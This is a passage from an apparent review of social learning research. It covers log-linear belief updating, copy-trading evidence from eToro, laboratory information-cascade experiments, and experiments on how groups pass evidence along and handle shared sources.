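People who average their neighbours' current opinions treat them as a full summary of what those neighbours know, and forget how the opinions formed. Molavi, Tahbaz-Salehi and Jadbabaie (2017), in *A Theory of Non-Bayesian Social Learning*, call this imperfect recall and ask which updating rules are consistent with it. People in their model also keep getting private signals, which they process correctly.

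Three further conditions lead to a single family of rules. The names of the options must not matter. A neighbour's stronger belief in an option must raise one's own. And a person's relative belief in A and B must depend only on their neighbours' relative beliefs in A and B, whatever those neighbours think of C. With three or more options, everyone must then update by

new log odds = evidence from own signal + Σ (weight × neighbour's log odds)

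where the sum includes the person's own previous belief. If the last condition is different, so that a person's belief in A depends only on their neighbours' beliefs in A, the result is averaging of the DeGroot kind.

At the level of the group, social sampling has the same log-linear form as the model of Molavi and colleagues, with a weight of exactly one on the past. But every member in their model holds and reports a degree of belief in each option, while social samplers report only a choice. The degrees of belief in social sampling exist only in the shares of the group that choose each option.

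The weights matter in the same way as the popularity exponent. Suppose two friends are each 90 percent sure of A. Someone whose weights add up to one will also be 90 percent sure. Someone who gives each friend a weight of one will be 99 percent sure, which is correct if the friends learned independently and too high if they learned from each other. Molavi and colleagues prove that groups whose weights add up to more than one can become certain of something false, and that groups whose weights add up to less than one never settle.

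Weights that add up to one avoid both problems but make learning slow. The group learns at a rate equal to an average of its members' signal quality, with more weight on members whose opinions reach more people. If 1,000 people have equally good signals, they gain confidence on average no faster than one person would alone, although luck affects them less. A rational group that could trace every opinion to its source would learn from all 1,000 signals each period. Its members would need to remember earlier reports, and might have to give some of those reports negative weight, as the tourist did with the review.

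### What a short run can show

In the model in *Informative Imitation* (Antić and Pei, 2026), each rational person sees how many of the last few people took a risky option, but not who was informed or how long the current run has lasted. Copying can make such a run more informative.

Suppose a restaurant across the river is equally likely to be good or bad. Half of all diners enjoy the trip and go whether or not the restaurant is good. The other half go only if they are at least two thirds sure it is good. One in five diners of each kind already knows the restaurant's quality. Everyone sees where the last three diners went.

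If uninformed reluctant diners never copy, each diner crosses the river with probability 0.6 when the restaurant is good and 0.5 when it is bad. A newcomer sees three crossings in a row 21.6 percent of the time when it is good and 12.5 percent when it is bad. Three crossings in a row therefore favour "good" by about 1.7 to 1, or 63 percent, which is too little to persuade a reluctant diner.

Now suppose newcomers always copy a run of three. If the restaurant is good, nobody has a reason to break a run once it starts, so eventually newcomers always see one. If it is bad, a reluctant diner who knows this turns up one time in ten and breaks the run, so newcomers see a run of three only about 42 percent of the time. Seeing a run now favours "good" by 2.4 to 1, a probability of 71 percent, which is enough to justify copying it.

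Both patterns are equilibria, so the same rational diners could end up in either. In a third equilibrium, they copy only some of the time. Copying makes runs of the same choice longer, and the longer a run is, the more people with information have had a chance to break it. A newcomer can't see a run's full length, but can infer that it has probably lasted a while. Antić and Pei prove that when there are several equilibria, the one with the most copying is at least as good for everyone as any other. If people see only the last choice, the amount of copying doesn't affect how much that choice reveals.

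The result can reverse if people learn that the restaurant exists only by seeing a recent diner go there or by finding out its quality directly. When most diners would enjoy the trip anyway and few are informed, more copying makes runs less informative because uninformed people keep discovering the restaurant through other diners. They go whatever its quality, so their choices are not evidence of whether it is good.

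## Do people copy this way? Evidence from a trading platform

The main field evidence for social sampling comes from the copy-trading platform eToro. In 2021, Krafft and colleagues published an analysis of almost a year of the company's records, from July 2011 to June 2012. The data cover 57,455 users and about 3.6 million user-days, with one entry per user for each day they were active.

Most of the trades were bets on exchange rates. The average trade used about $30 of a user's money, which borrowing raised to about $4,000. That is far too little to move a currency market, so a trader's results didn't depend on how many people copied them. To find someone to copy, users could search a table of everyone on the site and sort it by number of followers or by measures of performance. Just over half of those who copied anyone typically followed only one trader at a time.

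Krafft and colleagues treated each trader as an option, the trader's number of followers at the end of the previous day as popularity, and each day's trades as a new signal. The signal was good if the trades the trader opened that day would have made a profit if closed at the end of the day. The researchers used this measure because they didn't have the figures shown on users' screens.

### Popularity multiplied by performance

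Social sampling implies that a good day should bring a popular trader far more new followers than it brings an obscure one. Krafft and colleagues tested this with a regression that predicts each trader's share of the day's new followers from the trader's popularity, the latest signal, and the product of the two. The regression also allows for lasting differences between traders and between days.

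The coefficient on the multiplied term was 0.92, so each extra percentage point of popularity brought a trader 0.92 percentage points more of the day's new followers after a good day than after a bad one. The regression explained 37 percent of the variation in new followers, compared with 27 percent without the multiplied term. A regression that used only a trader's average return over 30 days explained less than 1 percent. Users responded to performance, but it is a poor predictor of who will gain followers unless one also knows who is popular.

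The researchers then fitted the social sampling model, trying ten values between 0.5 and 0.9 for η, which in the model is the chance that the best trader has a good day. The best fit was 0.51, a plausible ceiling on skill because 95 percent of users had good days less than 51 percent of the time.

But η would probably have come out low anyway, because the fit assumes that every existing follower chooses again each day. If good and bad days are equally common among popular traders, a trader with 1,000 followers should gain about 20 after a good day when η is 0.51, and about 400 when it is 0.7. Real followers don't move in numbers that large. In a later study of the same platform, *When Influence Misleads*, Joseph, Riedl and colleagues (2025) found that most users rarely changed whom they copied. A low η may therefore partly reflect how seldom people reconsider.

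The regression supports the same conclusion. With η at 0.51, social sampling implies a coefficient of about 0.04 on the multiplied term. By a rough calculation, a coefficient of 0.92 would require an η above 0.7. People choosing someone new seem to have reacted strongly to recent results, while people who already followed someone mostly kept following the same person.

### Did popularity track the posterior?

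If eToro's users were collectively rational, traders' shares of followers would equal their posterior probabilities. Krafft and colleagues calculated a posterior for each trader from all the good and bad days up to that point. They allowed for several equally good traders, partly because many traders had days with no data. They then scaled these probabilities to add up to one and compared them with the traders' shares of followers.

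| Traders included | Correlation | Correlation of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Those with at least one follower | 0.17 | 0.43 |

A correlation of 0.17 means the posterior accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in popularity, and one of 0.43 means about 18 percent. The highest correlation leaves out the many traders with no followers, and the logarithms reduce the influence of the few with very large followings.

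Correlation is also a much weaker test than equality. In this calculation, a trader with no record has a probability of one half of being among the best, and no trader's probability can exceed one. If shares of followers matched these probabilities, a trader with a perfect record would have at most twice as many followers as a trader with no record. But some traders had more than a thousand followers and most had none, so the shares can't have matched this posterior, however strongly the two were correlated.

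Krafft had made a similar comparison in the 2017 thesis by fitting a straight line to popularity and the posterior. The slope was about 1.5, which Krafft calls "quite close" to the 1.0 that a perfect match would give. But the slope describes an average, so individual traders can lie far from the line.

The correlations support the conclusion that traders with better records tended to be more popular. Users who ignored popularity and studied long records would have produced the same pattern, so the evidence of copying comes from the regression, not from the comparison with the posterior.

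### Slow learning, or sensible caution?

Krafft and colleagues also simulated a population of social samplers who chose among the real traders and earned those traders' actual profits and losses. The simulated followers earned more at some higher values of η than at 0.51. They concluded that eToro's users learned more slowly than their data allowed. At 0.51, it takes about 17 days of one trader doing well and another badly for the first to double its popularity relative to the second, while at 0.7 one such day more than doubles it.

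Whether the users should have moved faster depends on how much of a trader's record reflects skill. Krafft and colleagues describe day trading in currencies as usually little better than gambling, and acknowledge that past results may not predict future ones. Joseph and colleagues compared traders' 30-day returns with the same returns after shuffling the days, and found the real ones no more persistent. If returns are mostly luck, responding to them quickly is no advantage, and the faster simulated groups may have done well only because one year's winners happened to keep winning.

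Luck also limits what the site's data can show about collective rationality. If traders differ only in luck, followers lose nothing by all copying the same one, and a group that combined its evidence perfectly would earn no more than one that didn't. The data can still show how people combine popularity with performance, but they are a poor test of whether doing so benefits the group.

### The exponent and the rival models

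The 2016 preprint by Krafft and colleagues contains two tests that the published paper leaves out. It uses the same year of data but measures performance over 30 days instead of one.

In the first test, they tried several widely spaced values for the popularity exponent, and 1 fitted users' choices best. The result held for every other measure of performance they tried, including a one-day measure, and again in the following year's data. But in the thesis, Krafft let the exponent take any value and got about 0.73 for the whole year. For single days, the estimate sometimes reached 1 but was usually lower. With an exponent of 0.73, people consider a trader with 100 followers about 29 times as often as a trader with one, whereas an exponent of 1 would make it 100 times.

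The two estimates are not strictly comparable, because the formula changed. The preprint adds the smoothing constant after raising popularity to the exponent, and the thesis adds it before. Suppose 10,000 traders are active. In the preprint's formula, a trader with no followers gets about 1/10,000 of the weight of a trader with one, whatever the exponent. In the thesis's formula, lowering the exponent from 1 to 0.73 raises that fraction to about 1/830. Since most traders had no followers, the lower exponent may partly reflect how often people picked such traders, rather than how they weighed 100 followers against 10.

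Krafft's simulations suggest that an exponent of 0.73 would hurt a group's performance if everyone used it, which fits the earlier result that groups do best at 1. But with the popularity figures that users actually saw, 0.73 did only slightly worse than 1, so the users may have been behaving sensibly.

The published paper reports no test of the exponent, and the supplement, by its own description, covers only the data, the platform and the processing. The claim that people weigh popularity linearly therefore depends on the preprint, and the thesis casts doubt on that claim.

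The second test compared social sampling with five rival models. One used only popularity, and two used only performance. A fourth combined popularity and performance in a general regression, and the fifth added them together, as if some users chose by popularity and others by performance. The researchers fitted each model to part of the data and used it to predict new followers in the rest.

When the models predicted the last tenth of the year from the rest, social sampling had the smallest average error, at 0.0403 followers per trader per day, slightly below the popularity-only model's 0.0409. It was also the best at predicting which traders would gain any followers. But on squared error, which gives more weight to large misses, three of the five rival models did better over the same period, and the additive model did best.

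Social sampling's clearest success was in predicting new followers for traders who had more than 100 followers but had been losing money. Its errors here were about 35 percent smaller than those of the popularity-only and additive models, which both predict too many new followers for such traders.

In the following year's data, the popularity-only model made the better prediction about 68 percent of the time, although social sampling still had the smallest average error. According to the thesis, social sampling underestimated how many followers the most popular traders gained that year, and the site may have changed its design or its performance figures. Performance may also have mattered less to users. Even in the first year, the popularity-only model made the better prediction more than half the time when the researchers measured performance over one day or seven days.

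### Sorted lists and mixed crowds

People tend to choose what they see at the top of a list, and eToro let them sort traders by number of followers. Krafft and colleagues tried to account for this in their 2014 study of 100 days of data by looking separately at traders with no more than one follower and at followed traders outside the top 100, whom a user would have to scroll some way to find. In both groups, popularity still strengthened the effect of performance. They later added that a sorted list could make popular traders more popular but couldn't make popularity multiply the effect of performance, because users had no easy way to sort by both at once.

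That reply seems hasty. Users might sort by popularity, open the first few profiles and follow whoever is doing well. Traders near the top would then get more visitors, and more of those visitors would become followers after a good day, so the effects of position and performance would multiply, just as those of popularity and performance do in the model. Krafft and colleagues suggest this as one way users might carry out social sampling.

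Rank would be an imperfect guide to popularity because it doesn't show the size of a lead. The top trader is first whether they are ahead by one follower or by a thousand. If attention depends on rank, it will not be proportional to popularity. In 2021, the researchers also replied that users could easily have relied on performance figures alone, since the site displayed them prominently. This makes it more likely that people wanted to know what was popular, but doesn't show how much weight they gave to popularity.

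A second difficulty is that all the evidence in these studies comes from daily totals. The researchers acknowledge that some users probably behave quite differently from the model. This possibility deserves to be taken seriously because the additive model, a mixture of crowd-followers and performance-followers, predicted the totals nearly as well as a population of social samplers. Krafft and colleagues offer two guides that users posted online as evidence about individuals. Both recommend starting with the most-copied traders and then studying their statistics. This advice is close to social sampling, but users may not follow it.

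Followers can also have followers of their own. A copier's record partly repeats that of the trader they copy, so people could fall into redundancy neglect, treating the two records as independent evidence. Krafft and colleagues left this out of their model. Joseph and colleagues later found that the average correlation between two traders' 30-day returns was only 0.07, so the problem is probably small for most pairs, though it could be much larger among people who all copy the same star trader.

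### Later studies of copy-trading

Joseph and colleagues analysed 164,634 eToro traders between April and October 2013, when the number of people copying others had stopped growing. For each decision to copy someone, they compared the chosen trader with a random trader whom the same user was not copying. They estimated how popularity and 30-day performance, each put on a standard scale, affected the choice. The coefficient was 15.68 for popularity and 0.34 for performance. They conclude that people rely overwhelmingly on popularity and lose money as a result.

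This comes closer to a test of individual choices, but a large coefficient on popularity isn't evidence against social sampling. Most randomly selected traders have few followers or none, so people who considered traders in exact proportion to popularity would also nearly always choose the more popular of the pair. The estimate has no multiplied term either, and it doesn't test whether the weight on popularity is linear.

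Joseph and colleagues also report that a trader's popularity and 30-day performance had an average correlation of only 0.11 over time, and treat this as a sign that popularity is a poor guide. But under social sampling, popularity should reflect a trader's whole record, so it would correlate only weakly with the latest month's performance even if everyone used the rule perfectly.

Their profit figures are harder to explain away. Users who never copied made about 1 basis point (a hundredth of a percent) per trade on average, while those who copied lost about 11. Among the copiers, copied trades lost 61 basis points on average and their own trades lost 7. In contrast, *Decoding Social Influence and the Wisdom of the Crowd in Financial Trading Network* (Pan, Altshuler and Pentland, 2012), an earlier study of this kind of trading, found that social trades generally did better than individual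 ones. It also found that people influenced one another most in uncertain periods, and that this may have made markets overreact. The platform grew a lot between the two study periods, and neither study assigned people to copy at random, so it isn't clear whether copying became less profitable or different people took it up.

Users who often changed whom they copied did better than those who rarely changed. Joseph and colleagues suggest that switching helps people keep up with a changing market, but users who switch often may also be more attentive and do better for other reasons. In their simulations, users as a group earned more when they gave more weight to performance in choosing whom to copy. However, the simulated traders' performance partly carried over from one day to the next, while the real traders' 30-day returns showed little sign of persisting.

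Other research suggests that users look at more than these two numbers. *Social trading, communication, and networks* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) studies how people on a large platform start and stop following traders, and considers what traders write as well as how they perform. *The Impact of Finfluencers on Retail Investment* (Hull and Qi) uses data from four Nordic countries and finds that investors tend to follow people who have high returns relative to risk, trade often, and share their language or country. It also uses a source of random variation in who follows whom to show that the people followed change their followers' portfolios. The effect is particularly strong when an influencer has many followers. This is good evidence that copying matters, but it concerns what people do after choosing someone to follow.

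Copying may also change the quality of what people copy. In *Copy Trading*'s experimental market, participants took more risk when they could see how successful others were, and even more when they could copy them directly. With a signal that records only whether a trader made money, people can't tell skill from a risky bet that paid off. If such bets attract followers, a trader's popularity may come to reflect how much risk they take.

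### What would be a sharper test

Records of which profiles each user opened would let researchers test the two steps of social sampling separately. In the first step, a trader with twice as many followers should get twice as many visits. In the second, the chance that a visitor decides to follow should depend on the trader's latest results and not on the number of followers. If popularity also affected this decision, people would be using it twice, and the group would give too much weight to its old evidence.

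Only an experiment could separate the effect of popularity from the effects of position on the page and whatever else makes a trader attractive. A platform could list traders in random order while showing their true follower counts. It could also give a few randomly chosen traders some extra followers at the start. If people weigh popularity linearly, this lead should neither grow nor fade by itself, and later results should be able to overturn it. If the exponent is 0.73, the lead should fade even without new evidence.

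Researchers have already tried a limited intervention on eToro. MIT Media Lab's *Tuning Social Networks to Gain the Wisdom of the Crowd* describes how Yaniv Altshuler gave $20 trading coupons to 500 active traders as part of an effort to draw users' attention towards some traders and away from others. A similar scheme that recommended randomly chosen traders would show whether gaining followers leads a trader to gain more, and whether poor results can stop that growth.

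## Experiments on groups that copy

In a laboratory, researchers control the evidence each participant gets, so they can compare each choice with what a careful reasoner would have done. They can't do this on eToro, because nobody can tell what a user knew before deciding to copy someone. *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) tested the cascade model this way. Six participants took turns to guess which of two urns the experimenters were using. Each participant privately saw one ball, whose colour pointed to the right urn two times in three, and knew all the earlier guesses.

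Cascades formed in most of the rounds in which the early guesses agreed. But participants whose own ball contradicted a cascade went with the ball more than a quarter of the time. Each line had only six people, so there were few later guesses to show what such a break would lead to.

### Cascades that break and re-form

For *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2002 and 2003 with lines of 20 and 40 people, most of them students at Caltech and UCLA. A correct guess earned a dollar and a wrong one ten cents. According to the standard model, nearly every line this long should settle into one cascade and stay in it, but only 25 of the 322 lines did.

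| Signals are right | People in line | Lines | Lines with an unbroken cascade | Average cascades per line | Average length of a cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times in 9 | 20 | 116 | 5 | 3.5 | 2.4 choices |
| 5 times in 9 | 40 | 56 | 0 | 7.5 | 2.0 choices |
| 2 times in 3 | 20 | 90 | 12 | 3.0 | 3.3 choices |
| 2 times in 3 | 40 | 60 | 8 | 3.7 | 7.8 choices |

Participants lose little money by breaking a cascade when signals are weak. By a rough calculation, a participant who has seen two guesses for urn A and drawn a ball that favours B loses about 7 cents on average by going with the ball if signals are right five times in nine, and 22 cents if they are right two times in three. Goeree and colleagues also ran a single session with signals that were right three times in four, where the cost would be about 33 cents at the same rates of pay. In that session, 28 of 30 lines had an unbroken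 cascade. How easily laboratory cascades break therefore seems to depend a great deal on how weak the signals are.

To explain the results, Goeree and colleagues assume that people make mistakes, that they make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, and that everyone takes this into account. Every choice then depends at least slightly on the chooser's own signal, so later people can always learn something from it. As with the probability-matching diners described earlier, the public belief approaches certainty in the right answer.

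The data support this account. Of the participants who broke a cascade, 84 percent had a ball that contradicted it, so a break was evidence against the majority. Most broken cascades formed again on the same side, but wrong ones switched to the correct side more than 21 percent of the time, while correct ones switched to the wrong side less than 6 percent of the time.

In the 40-person lines with the better signals, these figures were 20 and 1.3 percent. If those rates held in a much longer line, about 94 percent of cascades would eventually be correct, compared with 77 percent in the standard model. But everyone guessed wrong in two of the lines, so 40 choices are not always enough for a correction.

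### Do people trust their own signals too much?

Mistakes alone don't explain all of Goeree and colleagues' results. When the evidence was evenly balanced, 85 percent of participants went with their own ball, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The researchers estimate that people treated their own signal as if it were 2.46 signals. The estimate falls to 1.81 if the model also allows some participants to guess at random and others to expect such guessing, so the size of the bias is uncertain.

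*Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined data from 13 such experiments and found a similar bias. People should abandon their own signal as soon as it is more likely to be wrong than right, but the average participant did so only when the odds against it were greater than 2 to 1. When following others was the better choice, most participants did not do it. An earlier version of the paper reports that participants earned 53 percent of the possible payoff in these situations, hardly more than they would have earned by choosing at random.

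Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, argue that Weizsäcker's method exaggerates the bias. Weizsäcker estimated the quality of the signals from the data, although the participants had been told the true figures. In small samples, chance can make these estimates badly wrong. In four sets of experiments, the estimates imply that even the first person in line, who has nobody to follow, should sometimes go against their own signal.

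Ziegelmeyer and colleagues used the true figures and 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people. They found that participants started to follow others when the chance that their own signal was wrong reached about 61 percent, rather than Weizsäcker's 68 percent. When participants should have followed others, they chose correctly 60 percent of the time and earned 87 percent of what the best choices would have earned. When they should have followed their own signal, they chose correctly 92 percent of the time and earned 93 percent of what the best choices would have earned.

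That makes the bias look small, but the comparison is lenient. If the best choice is right 65 percent of the time, someone who tosses a coin still earns 77 percent as much as someone who always picks it. The large gap between 60 and 92 percent correct choices is a better measure.

Doubts about whether others reason well can't fully explain this, because people also give too little weight to evidence that comes directly from someone else's draws. In *Not Learning from Others* (Conlon et al., 2026), participants saw their own signals and a partner's in identical animations, and still underweighted the partner's. Doubling the stakes made no difference, and neither did removing any sense of competition by not letting the partner guess. In a survey afterwards, 77 percent of participants said they had treated both sources alike, but these participants were 15 percent less sensitive to their partner's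 information than to their own.

### What the bias does for the group

Suppose signals are right 70 percent of the time and people follow their own when undecided. If everyone gives up a contrary signal once one option leads by two choices, the line ends up right 84.5 percent of the time. People who count their own signal as 2.46 signals would follow it until one option led by three. If they made no other mistakes, the line would end up right 93 percent of the time.

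Someone who goes against a lead of two has a 30 percent chance of being right, compared with 70 percent for following it. But few people face this choice before a cascade begins, and sometimes the lead is wrong. By a rough calculation, the people who go against it give a total of about a quarter of a correct answer fewer per line, while everyone far behind them becomes eight percentage points more likely to be right. A moderate bias toward one's own signal therefore makes the individual less likely to be right but helps the group. Random mistakes do more harm, because people keep making them long after the group has found the right answer.

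Some people may even knowingly accept a lower expected payoff so that those who choose later can learn from them. March and Ziegelmeyer, in *Altruistic Observational Learning*, had participants choose in two parallel lines, only one of which was visible to later participants. When the incentive to follow the herd was moderately weak, participants whose choices were visible went against their own signals less often than those whose choices were hidden. Unlike Banerjee's second diner, who had no reason to consider the people behind, these participants apparently did consider them, at least when they gave up little by doing so.

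A group can also have too much independence. *On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs* (Bernardo and Welch, 2001) models overconfident people who ignore the herd and so reveal what they know, but who also fail more often. The best share of such people depends on the size of the group, how overconfident they are, and how accurate their information is.

People do not always favour their own signals. In another set of experiments, March and Ziegelmeyer found that participants relied far too much on poor signals and slightly too much on medium ones, but also found cases of excessive herding. They attribute this herding to participants updating their beliefs incorrectly and misjudging how much information other people's choices contained.

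### Passing evidence through ten generations

In the urn experiments, each person gets one private signal and makes one choice. Hardy and colleagues instead designed groups to match the conditions of social sampling, including fresh evidence that everyone in a generation sees. Their first experiment had 600 online participants in three separate networks, each with ten generations of 20 people.

Participants played technicians who had to decide which of eight labels applied to a gemstone. Everyone in a generation saw the same results from four new laboratory tests for each label. Participants knew that a test came out positive 60 percent of the time if the label applied and 30 percent if it didn't. From the second generation on, they also saw the final decisions of one random person from the previous generation, and could ask to see another person's as often as they liked.

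If a group keeps its evidence, a label's popularity should reflect all the tests so far. Hardy and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between popularity and the results of all the tests. Popularity correlated much more strongly with the latest results alone, at 0.88, but the older evidence still helped to predict popularity after they controlled for the latest tests.

They then compared six models of how participants chose. For each social sampling model, they assumed that 19 percent of decisions were social, because participants asked to see another person's decisions in that share of trials. The best social sampling model typically missed a label's actual popularity by about 13.5 percentage points, slightly less than the roughly 14.6 points for a model in which people matched probabilities using only the latest tests. The researchers added this comparison while revising the paper.

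The 19 percent also limits how much a group could remember. If a fifth of each generation copied and the rest used only the latest tests, the previous generation's tests would count about a fifth as much as new ones, and tests from three generations back less than 1 percent as much. The true share of copiers was probably higher, since people who accepted the first decisions they saw had no need to ask for more. Even so, most of what these groups knew probably came from the last few generations.

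The second experiment relaxed some of the favourable conditions. Its 1,000 participants designed spaceships by choosing among eight parts. Good parts usually worked and bad parts usually failed. Each participant saw one randomly chosen design from the previous generation and how its parts had performed, but couldn't ask for a second design. They saw no evidence about parts that the design left out, so fewer people saw evidence about unpopular parts.

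| People per generation | Test flights seen | Good parts work | Correlation of popularity with all evidence | Most accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 60% of the time | 0.43 | Social sampling |
| 20 | 1 | 60% of the time | 0.39 | Social sampling |
| 20 | 4 | 80% of the time | 0.65 | Plain copying |
| 5 | 4 | 60% of the time | 0.29 | Social sampling |
| 5 | 1 | 60% of the time | 0.16 | Social sampling |

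Groups of five retained their evidence less well than groups of 20, as the theory predicts, though there were only a few groups of each size. Where social sampling was the most accurate model, its squared errors were 7 to 21 percent smaller than those of a plain copying model, in which people repeat the design they saw regardless of its results.

Plain copying was clearly the better fit to participants' choices when the evidence was strong. If good parts work 80 percent of the time and bad ones 20 percent, four flights without a failure favour "good" by 256 to 1. With 60 and 40 percent, they favour it by only 5 to 1. By Bayes' rule, participants should have reacted far more strongly to the better evidence, but they seem not to have. The followers on eToro also appeared to react too little to new results, but that might have been sensible caution, whereas in this experiment the odds were set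 by the design.

### When popularity is on display

Hardy's participants saw one person's decisions at a time, never a count of how many people had made each choice. The best-known experiment with visible counts is the Music Lab (2006), in which Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts ran the same online music market in several separate "worlds". Visitors could see how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. The same song could do well in one world and poorly in another, and the difference had to come from chance and copying.

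In 2012, Coco Krumme and colleagues reanalysed the Music Lab data by splitting each download into two steps, choosing a song to listen to and then deciding whether to keep it. Popularity affected only the first step, as social sampling requires. Hardy and colleagues cite the analysis as one of several precedents for their two-stage model. But the experiment only partly matches social sampling, because its counts included all past downloads rather than just the last period's choices, and listeners judged songs by their private reactions rather than by evidence that everyone shares.

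The result also doesn't show whether people sample in exact proportion to popularity. An online experiment by Wataru Toyokawa, Andrew Whalen and Kevin Laland, with 699 participants, suggests that this depends on the situation. They varied task difficulty and group size. People conformed more when tasks were harder, meaning that their preference for popular options was more than proportional, and they copied more in larger groups. Large groups with hard tasks were therefore the most likely to herd.

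This combination is a problem because early choices are more often wrong on a hard task, and if an exponent above 1 locks them in, a large group loses the most evidence.

### Noticing a shared source

None of these tasks asked participants to work out who had influenced whom, but *Naïve information aggregation in human social learning* (Fränken, Valentin and colleagues, 2024) did, to find out whether people avoid redundancy neglect. Participants imagined they had crash-landed on one of two planets. On one, two thirds of the fish were blue and one third red, and on the other the proportions were reversed. Over ten rounds, each person occasionally caught a fish and saw how two others, B and C, rated the two possibilities on a seven-point scale.

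In the first experiment, with 146 participants, B and C were computer-controlled and gave opposing ratings. Some participants learned that C could see B's ratings. Since C disagreed even after seeing them, C had probably caught several fish that suggested the opposite, and all the evidence together favoured the red planet. Only 34 percent of these participants ended up choosing red.

Averaged over all ten rounds, participants who knew who saw whom leaned more towards red than those who had different information or none. But a minority seems to have produced the difference. A model in which people take ratings at face value and tend to stick with their earlier answers best described 48 percent of participants. A similar model in which people correct for shared sources best described 24 percent.

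The next two experiments used groups of three real people, with 126 participants in one experiment and 129 in the other. Together, each group caught two red fish and one blue, so red was the better answer. When participants knew that C could see B's ratings, the face-value model best described 62 percent of those who had to combine the two sources, and the more careful model best described 10 percent.

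When participants didn't know who could see whom, the careful model sometimes favoured the wrong planet. It assumed that B and C reasoned perfectly, so it gave too much weight to ratings that real people had given carelessly or out of habit. Fränken and colleagues conclude that naive reasoning can be "surprisingly robust", because participants favoured the right planet on average.

The evidence for this is thin. In these two experiments, the average lean towards red was between 0.14 and 0.41 points on the seven-point scale, with standard errors from 0.25 to 0.44, so none of the averages clearly differs from neutral. In the last experiment, fewer than half the participants in this role chose red. The more convincing lesson is that correcting for shared sources helps people only if they also have a realistic idea of how others think, which the theorems on rational herds assume they have.

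### Different rewards, and where copying rules come from

Most of these experiments reward everyone for the same answer. *Social learning generates collective intelligence even among heterogeneous individuals* (2024) studies people whose rewards differ. In its online experiments, participants searched for high-paying options, and similar options paid similar amounts. An option that paid well for one person tended to pay well for others, but not exactly as well. In the model that best fitted their behaviour, people treat others' results as evidence about their own rewards, but as noisier evidence than their own results. Participants benefited from one another's searching despite the differences in their rewards.

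This result is more encouraging than the example in which a newcomer who likes spicy food joins a town that mostly likes mild food, because here people can treat a popular option as a hint, try something similar and see how well it suits them. They learn more this way than if they could only accept or reject the popular option. The result also depends on tastes being related, because other people's discoveries would be useless to someone whose rewards had nothing in common with theirs.

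People would also need a way to acquire such a rule. *Learning Together, Better, Faster* (Barfuss, Tittel and Mann, 2026) shows in a simulation that copying can develop from ordinary learning by reward. Two agents repeatedly guess which of two states the world is in, each after receiving a strong or weak signal. One guesses first, and the other sees that guess. Neither agent knows what the signals mean or has a built-in tendency to copy.

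Suppose the two states are equally likely and an agent relying only on its own noisy signal is right 69 percent of the time. The second agent then does best to copy the first when its own signal is weak and follow that signal when it is strong. By direct calculation, it is then right about 74 percent of the time. Agents in the simulation learn rules like this, and learning together raises rewards by up to 14 percent.

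Agents that have a reliable internal model of their environment also learn about twice as fast in pairs as alone. Agents that learn only by trial and error are slower in pairs, but they reach nearly the same level of reward in about the same time as a lone learner. The simulation partly addresses Sobel's complaint that models of copying rarely explain where their rules come from, but it has only two agents and doesn't show how strongly people in a crowd come to weigh popularity. Barfuss and colleagues cite 2025 work by Taylor-Davies and colleagues in which Bayesian models predicted people's social learning better than simple fixed rules did.

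### Why the experiments seem to disagree

In nearly all these experiments, people combine others' choices with their own evidence. The results differ on whether people rely on others too little, as Weizsäcker found, or too much, as the face-value reasoning in Fränken's experiments suggests.

One habit could produce both results. Suppose people give every earlier choice half the weight of their own signal, regardless of the evidence behind it. After two independent choices of A, they count one signal instead of two, so they follow others too little. After ten choices of A in a cascade where only the first two carried any evidence, they count five signals instead of two, so they follow others too much. Experiments with short lines of people will mostly show the first error, while those with long lines or networks full of shared sources will mostly show the second.

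Judging an option by how many people chose it is also less of a mistake in the laboratory than in the standard cascade model. Because participants often follow their own signals, a long run of identical choices is better evidence than a short one. March and Ziegelmeyer found that long laboratory cascades contained substantial public information and raised participants' earnings. Goeree and colleagues found that cascades became less likely to break the longer they lasted. This would be reasonable if participants understood that longer runs are better evidence, but it would also happen if they were simply counting choices.

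A choice between two urns can't separate these explanations, because it doesn't show how sure the person was. Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, therefore asked participants to reveal their beliefs and gave them signals of continuously varying strength. This lets researchers distinguish a person who would have followed the crowd whatever their signal from one who was close to breaking away.

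The kind of evidence also matters. In Hardy's first experiment, new tests kept arriving for every label, so a mistaken majority could never shut out new evidence. People can carry some evidence forward under these conditions, and the urn experiments show what happens when a mistaken majority can shut it out.

Pay may be another reason for the differences. Goeree's participants could earn 90 cents for a single guess, while those in Hardy's first experiment could earn a bonus of at most 50 cents in total. Social sampling requires people to sometimes choose an option that is probably not the best, and a 50-cent bonus gives them little reason to avoid such choices.
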